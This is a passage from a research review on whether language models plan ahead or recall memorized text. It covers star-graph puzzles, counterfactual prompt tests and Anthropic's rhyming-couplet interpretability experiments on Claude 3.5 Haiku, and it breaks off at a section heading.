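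One of their artificial tasks shows why a gap needn't come from planning. The first half of each sequence is random. The second half is drawn from the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. A model can solve this by marking every token after an "A", but the marks don't help it predict anything until the second half. Myopic models couldn't learn the task. The marks are pre-caching, but they are closer to a record of the text so far than to a choice of what to write.

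Rofin and colleagues also tested whether researchers rely on pre-cached features when they predict later words from a model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, they removed individual features and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also fitted linear probes to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to these probes than features that mattered for the next token. This supports breadcrumbs as the usual explanation for what probes find in ordinary text, but the result is again an average, so it is weak evidence about line endings in verse.

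### A puzzle that needs look-ahead

Researchers had found look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a much simpler puzzle to test whether next-token training can teach it. Several arms of equal length run out from a central node, and the model has to find the route from the center to the end of one arm. A small version has two arms:

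```
        7 → 2 → 9
      ↗
    4
      ↘
        1 → 5 → 3
```

The prompt lists the connections in random order, for example "5 3, 4 7, 2 9, 1 5, 7 2, 4 1", followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 3. The correct answer is "4 1 5 3".

Only the step after 4 is difficult. Both 7 and 1 are connected to 4, and nothing about them shows which leads to 3. The model has to trace the route back from the goal, from 3 to 5 to 1, before it can write "1". After that, each node has only one outward connection.

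Standard training makes the difficult step harder to learn. It uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each new one. The model can then predict "5" by using the preceding "1" to find "1 5" in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

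Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to trace routes. It has to learn the whole backward search from its errors on the first step alone. A nearly correct search predicts that step no better than a random guess, so partial progress doesn't lower the training loss. If there are c possible operations at each of l steps, the model may have to find the right combination among cˡ possibilities.

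On graphs with d arms, models trained this way chose the right arm about 1/d of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, even though the test graphs had the same shape as the 200,000 in training. The pretrained model GPT-2 large failed too. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always used the shortcut they had learned, following that node's arm to its end whether or not it led to the goal.

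The puzzle rules out recall better in large graphs than in small ones. There are about 80 trillion ways to label the seven nodes above from a set of 100 numbers, so a model would almost never see the same labeled graph twice. But the graph's six connections can be listed in only 720 orders. A model could learn where the answer appears in the list for each order and ignore the labels. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out this loophole. A graph with five arms of four nodes has 20 connections, which can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many to memorize.

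Rhyme allows a similar shortcut, because a model that can still see "fright" can learn to write "night" without planning ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained this way will introduce arbitrary twists in stories and then improvise a resolution. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### Changing what the model has to predict

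Models learned the puzzle easily when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the route backwards, as "3 5 1 4". Every step is then a simple lookup. In another experiment, the researchers kept the normal order but replaced the visible part of the answer with blanks during training, so the model had to work out the whole route from the prompt. This succeeded on some easier graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't fit the training data. Where it worked, models learned the later nodes first, which suggests they were working back from the goal.

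A less drastic change is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with enough data. The models still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a simplified model, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node leading to it. The extra prediction helps because it directly trains the first layer to find the goal.

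Removing the shortcut explains only part of multi-token training's advantage. The same researchers built a tree that branches at every step, where the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training made some progress there, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. Multi-token training also raised accuracy on a type of logic puzzle from 10% to 87%.

Other changes to training let models solve the star puzzle. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a model to predict its own next hidden state, and reports close to 100% accuracy on every star graph tested. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the original failure to excess training signal and gives several ways to avoid it. The failure therefore doesn't show that this kind of model is incapable of looking ahead.

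### New routes through a memorized graph

In these experiments, the prompt contains the whole graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead had models memorize a single large graph. In some training examples, the input was a node and the target was one of its neighbors. Together, these examples covered every connection in both directions. In others, the input was the end of an arm and the target was the route to it from the center. These covered only some of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. The model had therefore memorized every connection in a test route but had never been trained on the route itself.

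The models found the correct first step on new routes with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They could do this even when the route examples trained them only on that first step, which is surprising because some routes were ten steps long.

The explanation lies in how the models stored the graph. In the usual picture, a model keeps something like a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary list of numbers Φ(u), and a matrix W records which nodes are connected:

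score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe an alternative, which they call geometric memory:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Here training has adjusted the lists themselves, so that nodes close to each other in the graph have similar lists even if they never appeared together. The last node of an arm therefore has a list similar to that of the arm's first node. To take the first step, the model only has to pick the neighbor of the center whose list is most similar to the goal's, so it needs a single comparison instead of a ten-step search.

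The researchers found this pattern even in models trained only on individual connections. When they froze the lists so that the pattern couldn't form, the models failed to find new routes. It is still unclear why models store graphs this way, since a lookup table would also fit the data and takes less training to form.

A model can therefore both memorize and look ahead. It recalls the connections, but the route is new, and the model picks the first step because of where the route has to end. It is less clear whether the model plans the route, because it may never represent the nodes in between.

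Rhyme pairs might work the same way. A model could link "fright" directly with "anthracite" because both rhyme with "night", even if no training text pairs them. A corpus search would not reveal this link. This is speculative, because the experiments used only artificial graphs and small to medium-sized models. Results on comparable questions in ordinary language, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace, have been limited or mixed.

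### How far ahead, and along how many branches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much a model's hidden states before it starts writing have in common with its hidden states at later tokens. They trained a separate network to sort the hidden states into a limited number of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If A is the code for the prompt and B is the code for a later token, the mutual information is

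I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum is over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other.

The first experiment used an artificial language with fixed grammar rules. The shared information fell to about a fifth of its value at the first token by ten tokens ahead. Part of this drop could come from the task itself, because many continuations are grammatical and a later token may depend on choices the model hasn't made yet.

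The pattern was different when models had to find a route between two nodes. When the route had two intermediate nodes, the models' hidden states shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal. The second node is also directly connected to the goal, so a single lookup could narrow it down.

To study branches, they gave each graph two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For cases where the model wrote one of the correct routes, the table shows the information that the earlier hidden states shared with the other correct route, divided by the information they shared with the decoy.

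| Routes | Training | Unused route compared with decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next-token | 7.6 | 92% |
| Short | Multi-token | 6.3 | 88% |
| Long | Next-token | 1.5 | 60% |
| Long | Multi-token | 1.8 | 85% |

The unused route stood out from the decoy in every case, though much less when routes were long. This doesn't show that the models compared the two correct routes. A model could register that both connect the start to the goal as part of reading the graph, and the researchers didn't change the hidden states to test whether the unused route affected the answer.

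Next-token training did well on the short routes but not on the star graphs. The short routes may have been easier to learn because the start and goal had the same labels every time and either of two routes was acceptable. Multi-token training had no consistent advantage across these experiments.

### From small models to large ones

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on the star puzzle, ranging from one with 1.6 million weights to some of the largest available. The models had to give only the first step, so the shortcut could not help them, and they could not write out any reasoning. Depth is the number of nodes on each arm, so the example above has a depth of three. A model passed a given depth if it did reliably better than chance for at least one number of arms, even by a small margin.

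The smallest model, trained from scratch, could learn the puzzle at depth three but not at depth four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached depth five with additional training. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it reached depth seven with worked examples in its prompt. A very large increase in size therefore added only a few steps, although newer models may go further.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Large models trained at depth five could solve puzzles up to depth eight, but models trained directly at depths six to eight never beat chance. When the researchers taught a model to write out its backward search, it solved puzzles of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. In earlier work, small models trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles had also learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything down. Ordinary text also mixes short and long dependencies,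 so it may teach look-ahead better than puzzles of a single depth.

This kind of depth limit is unlikely to stop a model from planning a rhyme. For the couplet about fright, the model has to find a word that rhymes and fits the theme, then write towards it, which probably takes only a few steps. The limit matters more for long plans that a model has to work out without writing anything down.

The star puzzle also gives the model its destination, while a poet has to choose one. A model that can trace a route back from 3 can use a known ending to determine its next step. These experiments don't test whether a language model picks "night" for itself at the line break.

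## Altered and unfamiliar prompts

Outside researchers can choose the prompts they give a large commercial model, even though they can't choose its training data. If they alter a familiar prompt so that the memorized continuation is no longer right, a model that gives it anyway is probably relying on recall. Such tests need no access to hidden states, so researchers can run them on the newest models. But the tests show only what a model writes, and it could write the same ending whether or not it prepared for it.

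### Ending a famous saying differently

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of them, Memo Trap, has 936 items. A typical prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", the ending of the well-known saying. Random guessing would score 50%.

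In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size, from above 50% in the smallest models to below 50% in the largest. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. A model that doesn't know the saying would be right about half the time by chance, so the small models' higher scores don't necessarily show that they followed the instruction.

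*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on the same items, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

| Prompt | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| One solved example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| One solved example with its reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

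The last row uses a harder measure because the models had to write out their reasoning and the answer instead of choosing between two options. The smallest model probably couldn't produce the reasoning. But the model with 62 billion weights went from 31% to 90% with no change to its weights. It could already avoid the memorized ending, so its original failures reflect its default behavior more than its ability.

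Small open models still often fail this test. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) report in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that three models with 2 to 8 billion weights and no chat training scored 25% to 27% on the proverb endings. Adjusting a few attention heads raised all three scores to about 75%. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) covers reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on Memo Trap when they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when it began to use extended reasoning and then held steady.

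McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that prefers "fonder" might go on to write more, as in "fonder, but the suitcase grow heavy", so an answer marked wrong could be part of a correct plan. Memo Trap also leaves almost nothing to plan, because the prompt names the required word and the model has to write it immediately. A prompt that stopped at "Absence makes" would be a better test of anticipation, because the model would have to choose words that lead up to the required one, for example "even a light suitcase heavy". It would test whether the model can write towards a given word, but not whether it would choose an ending word without being given one.

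### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from single phrases to whole tasks. They paired 11 familiar tasks with counterfactual versions, which keep the general method but change a rule, and compared how often a model answered each version correctly. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how to add and carry should manage both, while one that has memorized sums should do much worse in base 9.

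GPT-4, when told to work step by step, solved 98% of two-digit sums in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Misunderstanding base 9 can explain only part of this gap, because GPT-4 passed 90% of the comprehension checks, which asked for the number after a given one. (In base 9, 20 comes after 18.)

Familiarity seems to explain more of it. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which are common in computing. It scored only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, although these are closer to base 10. Sixteen worked examples raised the base-9 score to 88%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the experimental design is still useful.

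One task used famous melodies, including "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". GPT-4 named the right note 64% of the time in C major and 45% in other keys. Wu, Qiu and colleagues say this drop is hard to interpret. A musician might store a tune as a pattern that works in any key, or recall it in C major and then shift each note. The second method adds a step, so a model that uses it could fail because the altered task is harder.

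The same two-step method could also let a model pass an altered test by recall. In a logic task, the researchers rewrote true statements about everyday things to make them false. If a new version replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model could switch the word back and retrieve the stored answer. Similarly, after "Twinkle, twinkle, little moon", a model could recall "How I wonder what you are" and change only the end to rhyme with "moon", giving "How I wonder, late and soon".

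### Planning puzzles in disguise

In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in AI research, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, one block at a time. A disguised version, often called Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the words that describe them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, changes "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3". The change does not affect a conventional planning program, which works only from the rules, but a language model can no longer use what it has learned about the original words.

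Early models did badly even on the plain puzzles and solved almost none of the disguised ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the test with 360 new puzzles of eight kinds and used a program to check every solution.

| Solver | Plain puzzles solved | Disguised puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
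| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Memorized solutions can't explain the best scores because the puzzles were new, and the Blocksworld ones had up to 477 blocks. Familiar words still helped most models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly lower without them.

A model might recognize a puzzle despite the disguise. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It never recognized the other four. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, the disguise should have hurt its performance more on the kinds it didn't recognize. But the number of puzzles it solved fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 for the recognized kinds and from 141 to 134 for the others.

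In Blocksworld, Gemini may still have used a stored method to produce new sequences of moves. It often moved every block to the table and then built the target from scratch, which is a well-known strategy.

These puzzles involve a different kind of planning from a couplet, because a reasoning model can work out its moves in writing. Gemini wrote much more reasoning for the disguised puzzles. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld puzzle. Once a model has written down a plan, it can read the plan back like any other text. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether its hidden states hold a word it hasn't yet written.

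### Recitation in newer models

Newer models may still be reciting even if they succeed on disguised puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing single phrases in elementary-school problems could reduce the performance of two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) made a similar test from 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick and the solution is just to count the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both versions ten times each.

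The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Nearly all their wrong answers to the altered riddles relied on a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided this mistake, but each of the other models gave a trick answer to more than a third of the altered riddles.

However, a model could have learned to expect a trick without remembering the particular riddle, since most questions that sound like riddles have one. To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Those that reproduced more also solved more of the originals, but better models may just be better at both.

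The results for individual riddles are more convincing. When a model had memorized a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. Recall of the particular riddle would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by general ability or a general habit of expecting tricks.

People showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so they compared people who hadn't memorized the riddles with models that often had. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have improved their results. Its absence is useful for studying anticipation, because the models couldn't draft an answer before giving it.

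### What a failure or a success can show

An altered prompt has a different right answer, but it is also less familiar, and it may be harder or less clear. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of recall unless it is the right answer to the original prompt. Suppose a researcher asks for a rhyming line after "Twinkle, twinkle, little moon". If the model writes "How I wonder what you are", it is probably reciting. If it writes a clumsy new line that doesn't rhyme, the unfamiliar prompt or poor rhyming ability is a better explanation.

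If a model succeeds on an altered prompt, it can't have recalled the whole answer unless the altered text is also in the training data. Researchers should search for that text, because parodies of famous lines can become famous themselves. For example, "Twinkle, twinkle, little bat" would be a poor choice, because Lewis Carroll used it in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and followed it with "How I wonder what you're at".

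Even when a model succeeds with new text, it may be using stored rhyme pairs, set phrases or templates. Success also doesn't show that the model chose a later word in advance, because it may have improvised the ending. Frontier models can certainly compose something new, since they now prove mathematical results that nobody had proved before, but how they arrive at a particular word is still an open question.

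### A matched set of couplets

The riddle pairs suggest a better way to use altered prompts to study anticipation. Researchers could write opening lines for couplets, in sets of four, that differ in how much memorized wording could help the model complete the couplet.

| Version | First line | A possible second line | Stored wording that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Twinkle, twinkle, little star | How I wonder what you are | The whole line |
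| One-word alteration | Twinkle, twinkle, little moon | Will you fade from heaven soon? | Part of the original line, or a common rhyme pair |
| New couplet, same rhyme | Sailors steering by a star | Hope the harbor isn't far | A common rhyme pair |
| New couplet, rare rhyme | Farmers still believe the myth | Giants raised the monolith | Very little |

All four lines have the same rhythm and length, so neither can account for differences in the results. The first and third lines also end in the same word. If the model behaves differently after them, the cause must lie in the rest of the line, and the memorized second line is an obvious candidate. The fourth line ends in a word with few common rhymes, so the model is unlikely to have memorized a suitable pair. Researchers should still check the finished couplets for familiar wording.

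A useful fifth line to add is "Twinkle, twinkle, little car". It is as odd as the version with the moon, but it still rhymes with the stored second line. If a model does well with the car and badly with the moon, the moon version probably causes trouble because the stored line no longer rhymes. If the model does badly with both, the unfamiliar wording may be enough to cause the errors.

Researchers could check comprehension here too, by asking the model separately which words rhyme with "moon" and "myth". If it can't name any rhymes for "myth", a failure on the fourth line isn't evidence about planning. They should also have the model write the second line without any written reasoning. Otherwise it could draft the couplet first and then copy the draft.

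Counting correct rhymes isn't enough, because a model that improvises can rhyme as well. The words before the rhyme are more informative, and Maar and colleagues' regeneration test can measure how well they prepare for it. Here the model would see only "Giants raised the", and its score would be how often it adds a word that rhymes with "myth". A high score could come from the subject alone, since giants and myths might suggest a monolith in prose as well. The researchers therefore also need unrhymed lines about the same subjects. Let s be the share of rhymed lines for which the model supplies a word with the right sound, and s₀ the share for the unrhymed lines. Then

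preparation = s − s₀.

A high s for the original only confirms that the model has memorized the nursery rhyme. If preparation is clearly positive for both new couplets, familiar rhyme pairs can't be the whole explanation. If it is positive only for the couplet with the common rhyme, stored pairs become a more likely explanation, although the model may also have had too few rhymes for "myth" to choose from.

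One set of couplets would prove little, because a single line can be unusually easy or hard. Researchers would need dozens of sets and several continuations of each first line, and they should choose the alterations before seeing any results.

Preparing for rare rhymes is good behavioral evidence that a model writes towards an ending, but it doesn't show when the model chose the word. The model might have represented only the rhyme sound at the line break and chosen "monolith" after writing "Giants". To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states at the line break and see which words change, as Lindsey and colleagues did with a rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

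## The rhyming-couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. The model took its most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The study of how it arrived at "rabbit" is the best-known evidence that a language model can choose a rhyme in advance.

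Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that the researchers set out to show that the model improvised rather than planned. They expected one pathway to keep the line sensible and another to make it rhyme, with the two meeting only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues later found roughly this in Gemma-2-2B, but Haiku seemed to work differently.

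### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

To find out where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced one another and the output on this one prompt. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, kept the attention patterns that the model had used, and added correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They then worked backwards from the output "rabbit", dropped the weaker influences and grouped similar features by hand. The main path had three steps:

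1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "it" and similar sounds.
2. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
3. At the end of the unfinished second line, the features from the line break fed into others that made the model more likely to write "rabbit".

The full graph also had features for earlier sounds in the rhyme, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

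A second graph, traced back from the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features. These promoted other features that are usually active just before a comparison such as "like a". So the graphs linked "rabbit" both to the end of the line and to the earlier word "like", as backward planning requires.

These graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to the line break when it reached the rhyme. They also describe the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues treated them as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in Haiku itself.

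### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Maar and colleagues quote the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". It drops the earlier comparison, since "like a" would lead poorly into "habit".

Both lines begin with "His hunger was", so the suppression didn't change the next token. Nainani and colleagues' test for planning requires that change, so this example would fail it. The example fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition better, because the "rabbit" features affected both the last word and the phrase leading up to it.

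The researchers also injected a feature for "green", which they had found representing a planned ending in another poem. The model then wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this broke the rhyme. They sampled the second line 500 times per experiment to estimate how often each ending appeared.

Next they tried the same intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". This changed the last word only when done at the line break, so the "green" feature in Haiku seems to work as information that the model looks up later. If the feature simply pushed the model to write "green", the intervention should work best immediately before the last word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that pattern in small open models.

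This test used only one poem. Jacopin also points out that Lindsey and colleagues didn't report how strongly they steered or how probable the new word was without steering. The same steering strength could be too weak at one token and adequate at another, so repeating the test at several strengths would help.

### The test on 25 poems

The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" and report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, that is 35 successes in 50 attempts, and the true rate probably lies between about 56% and 81%. They printed these successes:

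| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
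| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

One of the lines counted as a "rabbit" success ends in "hare", so the count may include close synonyms. If it does, 70% is slightly too high for the exact word. The "hare" line also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the spelling.

### Why a stored couplet is a poor explanation

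Haiku could in principle have memorized the carrot couplet. But if the features at the line break had only pointed to a stored line, suppressing them should have either left that line intact or garbled it. Haiku instead wrote a line ending in "habit", which memorization could explain only if the model had stored that second line too.

The injected words are even harder to explain by recall. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", "fall", "delight" or "Claude", so it can't have come from a stored rhyme pair. The model is also unlikely to have memorized a couplet in which a bot named Claude tries to be "helpful and green". This is close to the "spoon" test proposed earlier, because the researchers chose an unrelated ending and the model wrote a new line that reached it.

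Haiku could still have recalled the rhyme. "Grab it" and "rabbit" are an obvious pair for comic verse, and the model may well have learned them together. That would explain why it represented "rabbit" at the line break, but not why that representation then led it to write "like".

The location of the features is weaker evidence of planning. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks, including in tasks unrelated to poetry. A model reciting a memorized poem might store the poem's identity there too.

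### How well the new lines prepare for their endings

A line can end in the injected word without leading up to it. "Hop and bounce like a" leads up to "rabbit" very well, and "the path of a lone white" fairly well, but "Who loved to chat like a" gives no hint of a rabbit. In three of the four "green" lines, "green" comes after an adjective and the word "and", where almost any adjective would be grammatical. The fourth ends with the stock phrase "verdant green".

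So the printed lines are better evidence that an injected word controls a line's ending than that it shapes the words before it. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test could measure the second effect by checking whether Haiku, given only "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and", adds "green" more often than it does after a line written without the injection. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report such a test. Its result isn't obvious, because Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines in open models often still led up to the original rhyme.

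The injected feature might also change the subject of the line. A line about meadows, for example, is more likely to include "green". But a change of subject wouldn't by itself put the word at the end. Counting how often "green" appeared earlier in the line, and how many unsteered lines ended in "green", would help settle this.

### What remains uncertain

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or that the model may not always plan, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations. They also chose their case studies from the prompts where their method worked, and they describe the results as existence proofs. The study therefore doesn't establish how often Haiku plans its rhymes.

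The injection test also leaves this open, because it shows that Haiku can write towards a word placed at the line break, but not that the model normally puts one there. Suppose half of the 25 poems had no natural planned-word features. To succeed in 70% of poems overall, injection must have worked in at least 40% of that half, even if it worked in all the others. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the injection may have created plans where the model would otherwise have improvised.

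Suppression is more relevant to what the model normally does, because it acts on features that were already active. But the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which does more than remove them. If this negative signal affects the computation at later tokens, it could steer the model away from "rabbit" even if the model would normally have chosen that word only when it reached the end of the line. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test of whether the model needed them.

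Rabbits and carrots go together so often that "carrot" might activate "rabbit" in any text, even when no rhyme is due. This can't explain "habit", which has no connection with carrots, and the graph traces both words to the rhyming features. But "rabbit" had support from both the rhyme and the mention of a carrot, so this couplet is a poor guide to how Haiku chooses a rhyme when the subject doesn't suggest one. A first line about a lost key that ended in "grab it" would keep the rhyme and remove the association with carrots.

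Injected states may also be unlike any that the model produces on its own. Haiku would rarely plan to end a couplet on a word that doesn't rhyme. In the same study's experiment on antonyms and synonyms, the researchers had to inject features at six times their natural strength, which they called unnatural. The poem results could be partly a response to an unusual state, although the model wrote a grammatical line ending in "green", which suggests that it could use the injected state.

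A later study from Anthropic reached a similar result without the transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. In the description of the hidden state at the carrot couplet's line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they replaced Haiku's original hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Haiku consistently ended its line with "mouse".

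This makes it unlikely that the original result came from a quirk of the transcoder. But the edit also changed the food, and cheese suggests a mouse about as strongly as a carrot suggests a rabbit, so this was still not a clean swap of one word. The Haiku result appears only briefly, in an appendix, without a success rate. Several researchers worked on both studies.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment, because the model's weights and the transcoder are private. Maar and colleagues make this criticism and describe the evidence as a small number of persuasive examples. The training data is private too, so outsiders can't search it for the couplet or count how often "grab it" and "rabbit" occur together. Attempts to repeat the finding have therefore used open models, with mixed results.

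### A couplet that later models may know

Haiku can't have learned the couplet from the study, because Anthropic released the model in October 2024 and published the study in March 2025. Later models could have learned it from the study or from texts that quote it. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* and Anthropic's own summary both printed the two lines, and other researchers have quoted them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* used the couplet again as an opening example.

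According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to August 2025, and the data for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 runs to January 2026. All four models could therefore have been trained on pages that contain the couplet, though this doesn't show that they were or that they memorized it. Anthropic says the data for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, includes public information from the internet and was deduplicated, which removes repeated text. Deduplication makes memorization less likely, but it may miss a couplet quoted in many different articles.

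This matters for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main poetry experiment, which used the carrot couplet on Opus 4.6. In the unsteered completion they print, Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the same line Haiku wrote. Opus 4.6 may have memorized it, but two models from the same company could also arrive at the same line independently. The description of the hidden state at the line break contained other possible endings, such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit", but this is only slight evidence against exact recall because these descriptions often include invented details.

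Steering Opus 4.6 towards "mouse" worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the hidden state, which had worked on Haiku, had no effect. Memorization could explain these results, because a model that had memorized the line could resume reciting it from the words of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons why their steering had limited success: they may have changed the wrong layer, the plan may be spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt hidden state may be inaccurate.

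Even finding "rabbit" at the line break is now harder to interpret. A model trained on articles about this experiment could associate the first line with rabbits, and with the word "habit", without working out any rhyme. Researchers who test newer models should write new first lines and keep them private until the tests are finished. They could still include the carrot couplet for comparison, since the models have probably seen it.

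## Rhyming experiments on open models

Anyone can download an open model and change its hidden states, so researchers outside Anthropic have looked for planned rhymes in more than two dozen such models. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion weights, while Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models uses the line break to control its rhyme. The data conflict much less than the conclusions, because the researchers changed hidden states at different places in the prompt.

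### Changing a cue or changing a plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright," already plans to end the next line on "night". The researcher could change the hidden state at "fright" to resemble the one for "fear". The model would then probably end its line on a word like "appear", whichever explanation is true. A model that plans would plan for the new sound, one that improvises would look back at the end of the line and pick a rhyme for "fear", and one that has stored rhyme pairs would retrieve a partner for "fear". Changing the state at the rhyme word is much like editing the prompt, so a new ending shows only that the model rhymes with the first line.

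Changing the hidden state at the line break is a better test because it leaves the word "fright" in place. A model that improvises, or that retrieves a stored pair at the last moment, can still attend to "fright" and write "night". If the model writes "appear" instead, the changed hidden state has outweighed the visible word, which is closer to changing a plan. But the line break might hold only a copy of the rhyme sound, which the model uses at the end of the line instead of attending to "fright". To rule that out, the researcher has to show that the words in between change to suit the new ending.

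### Results at the rhyme word

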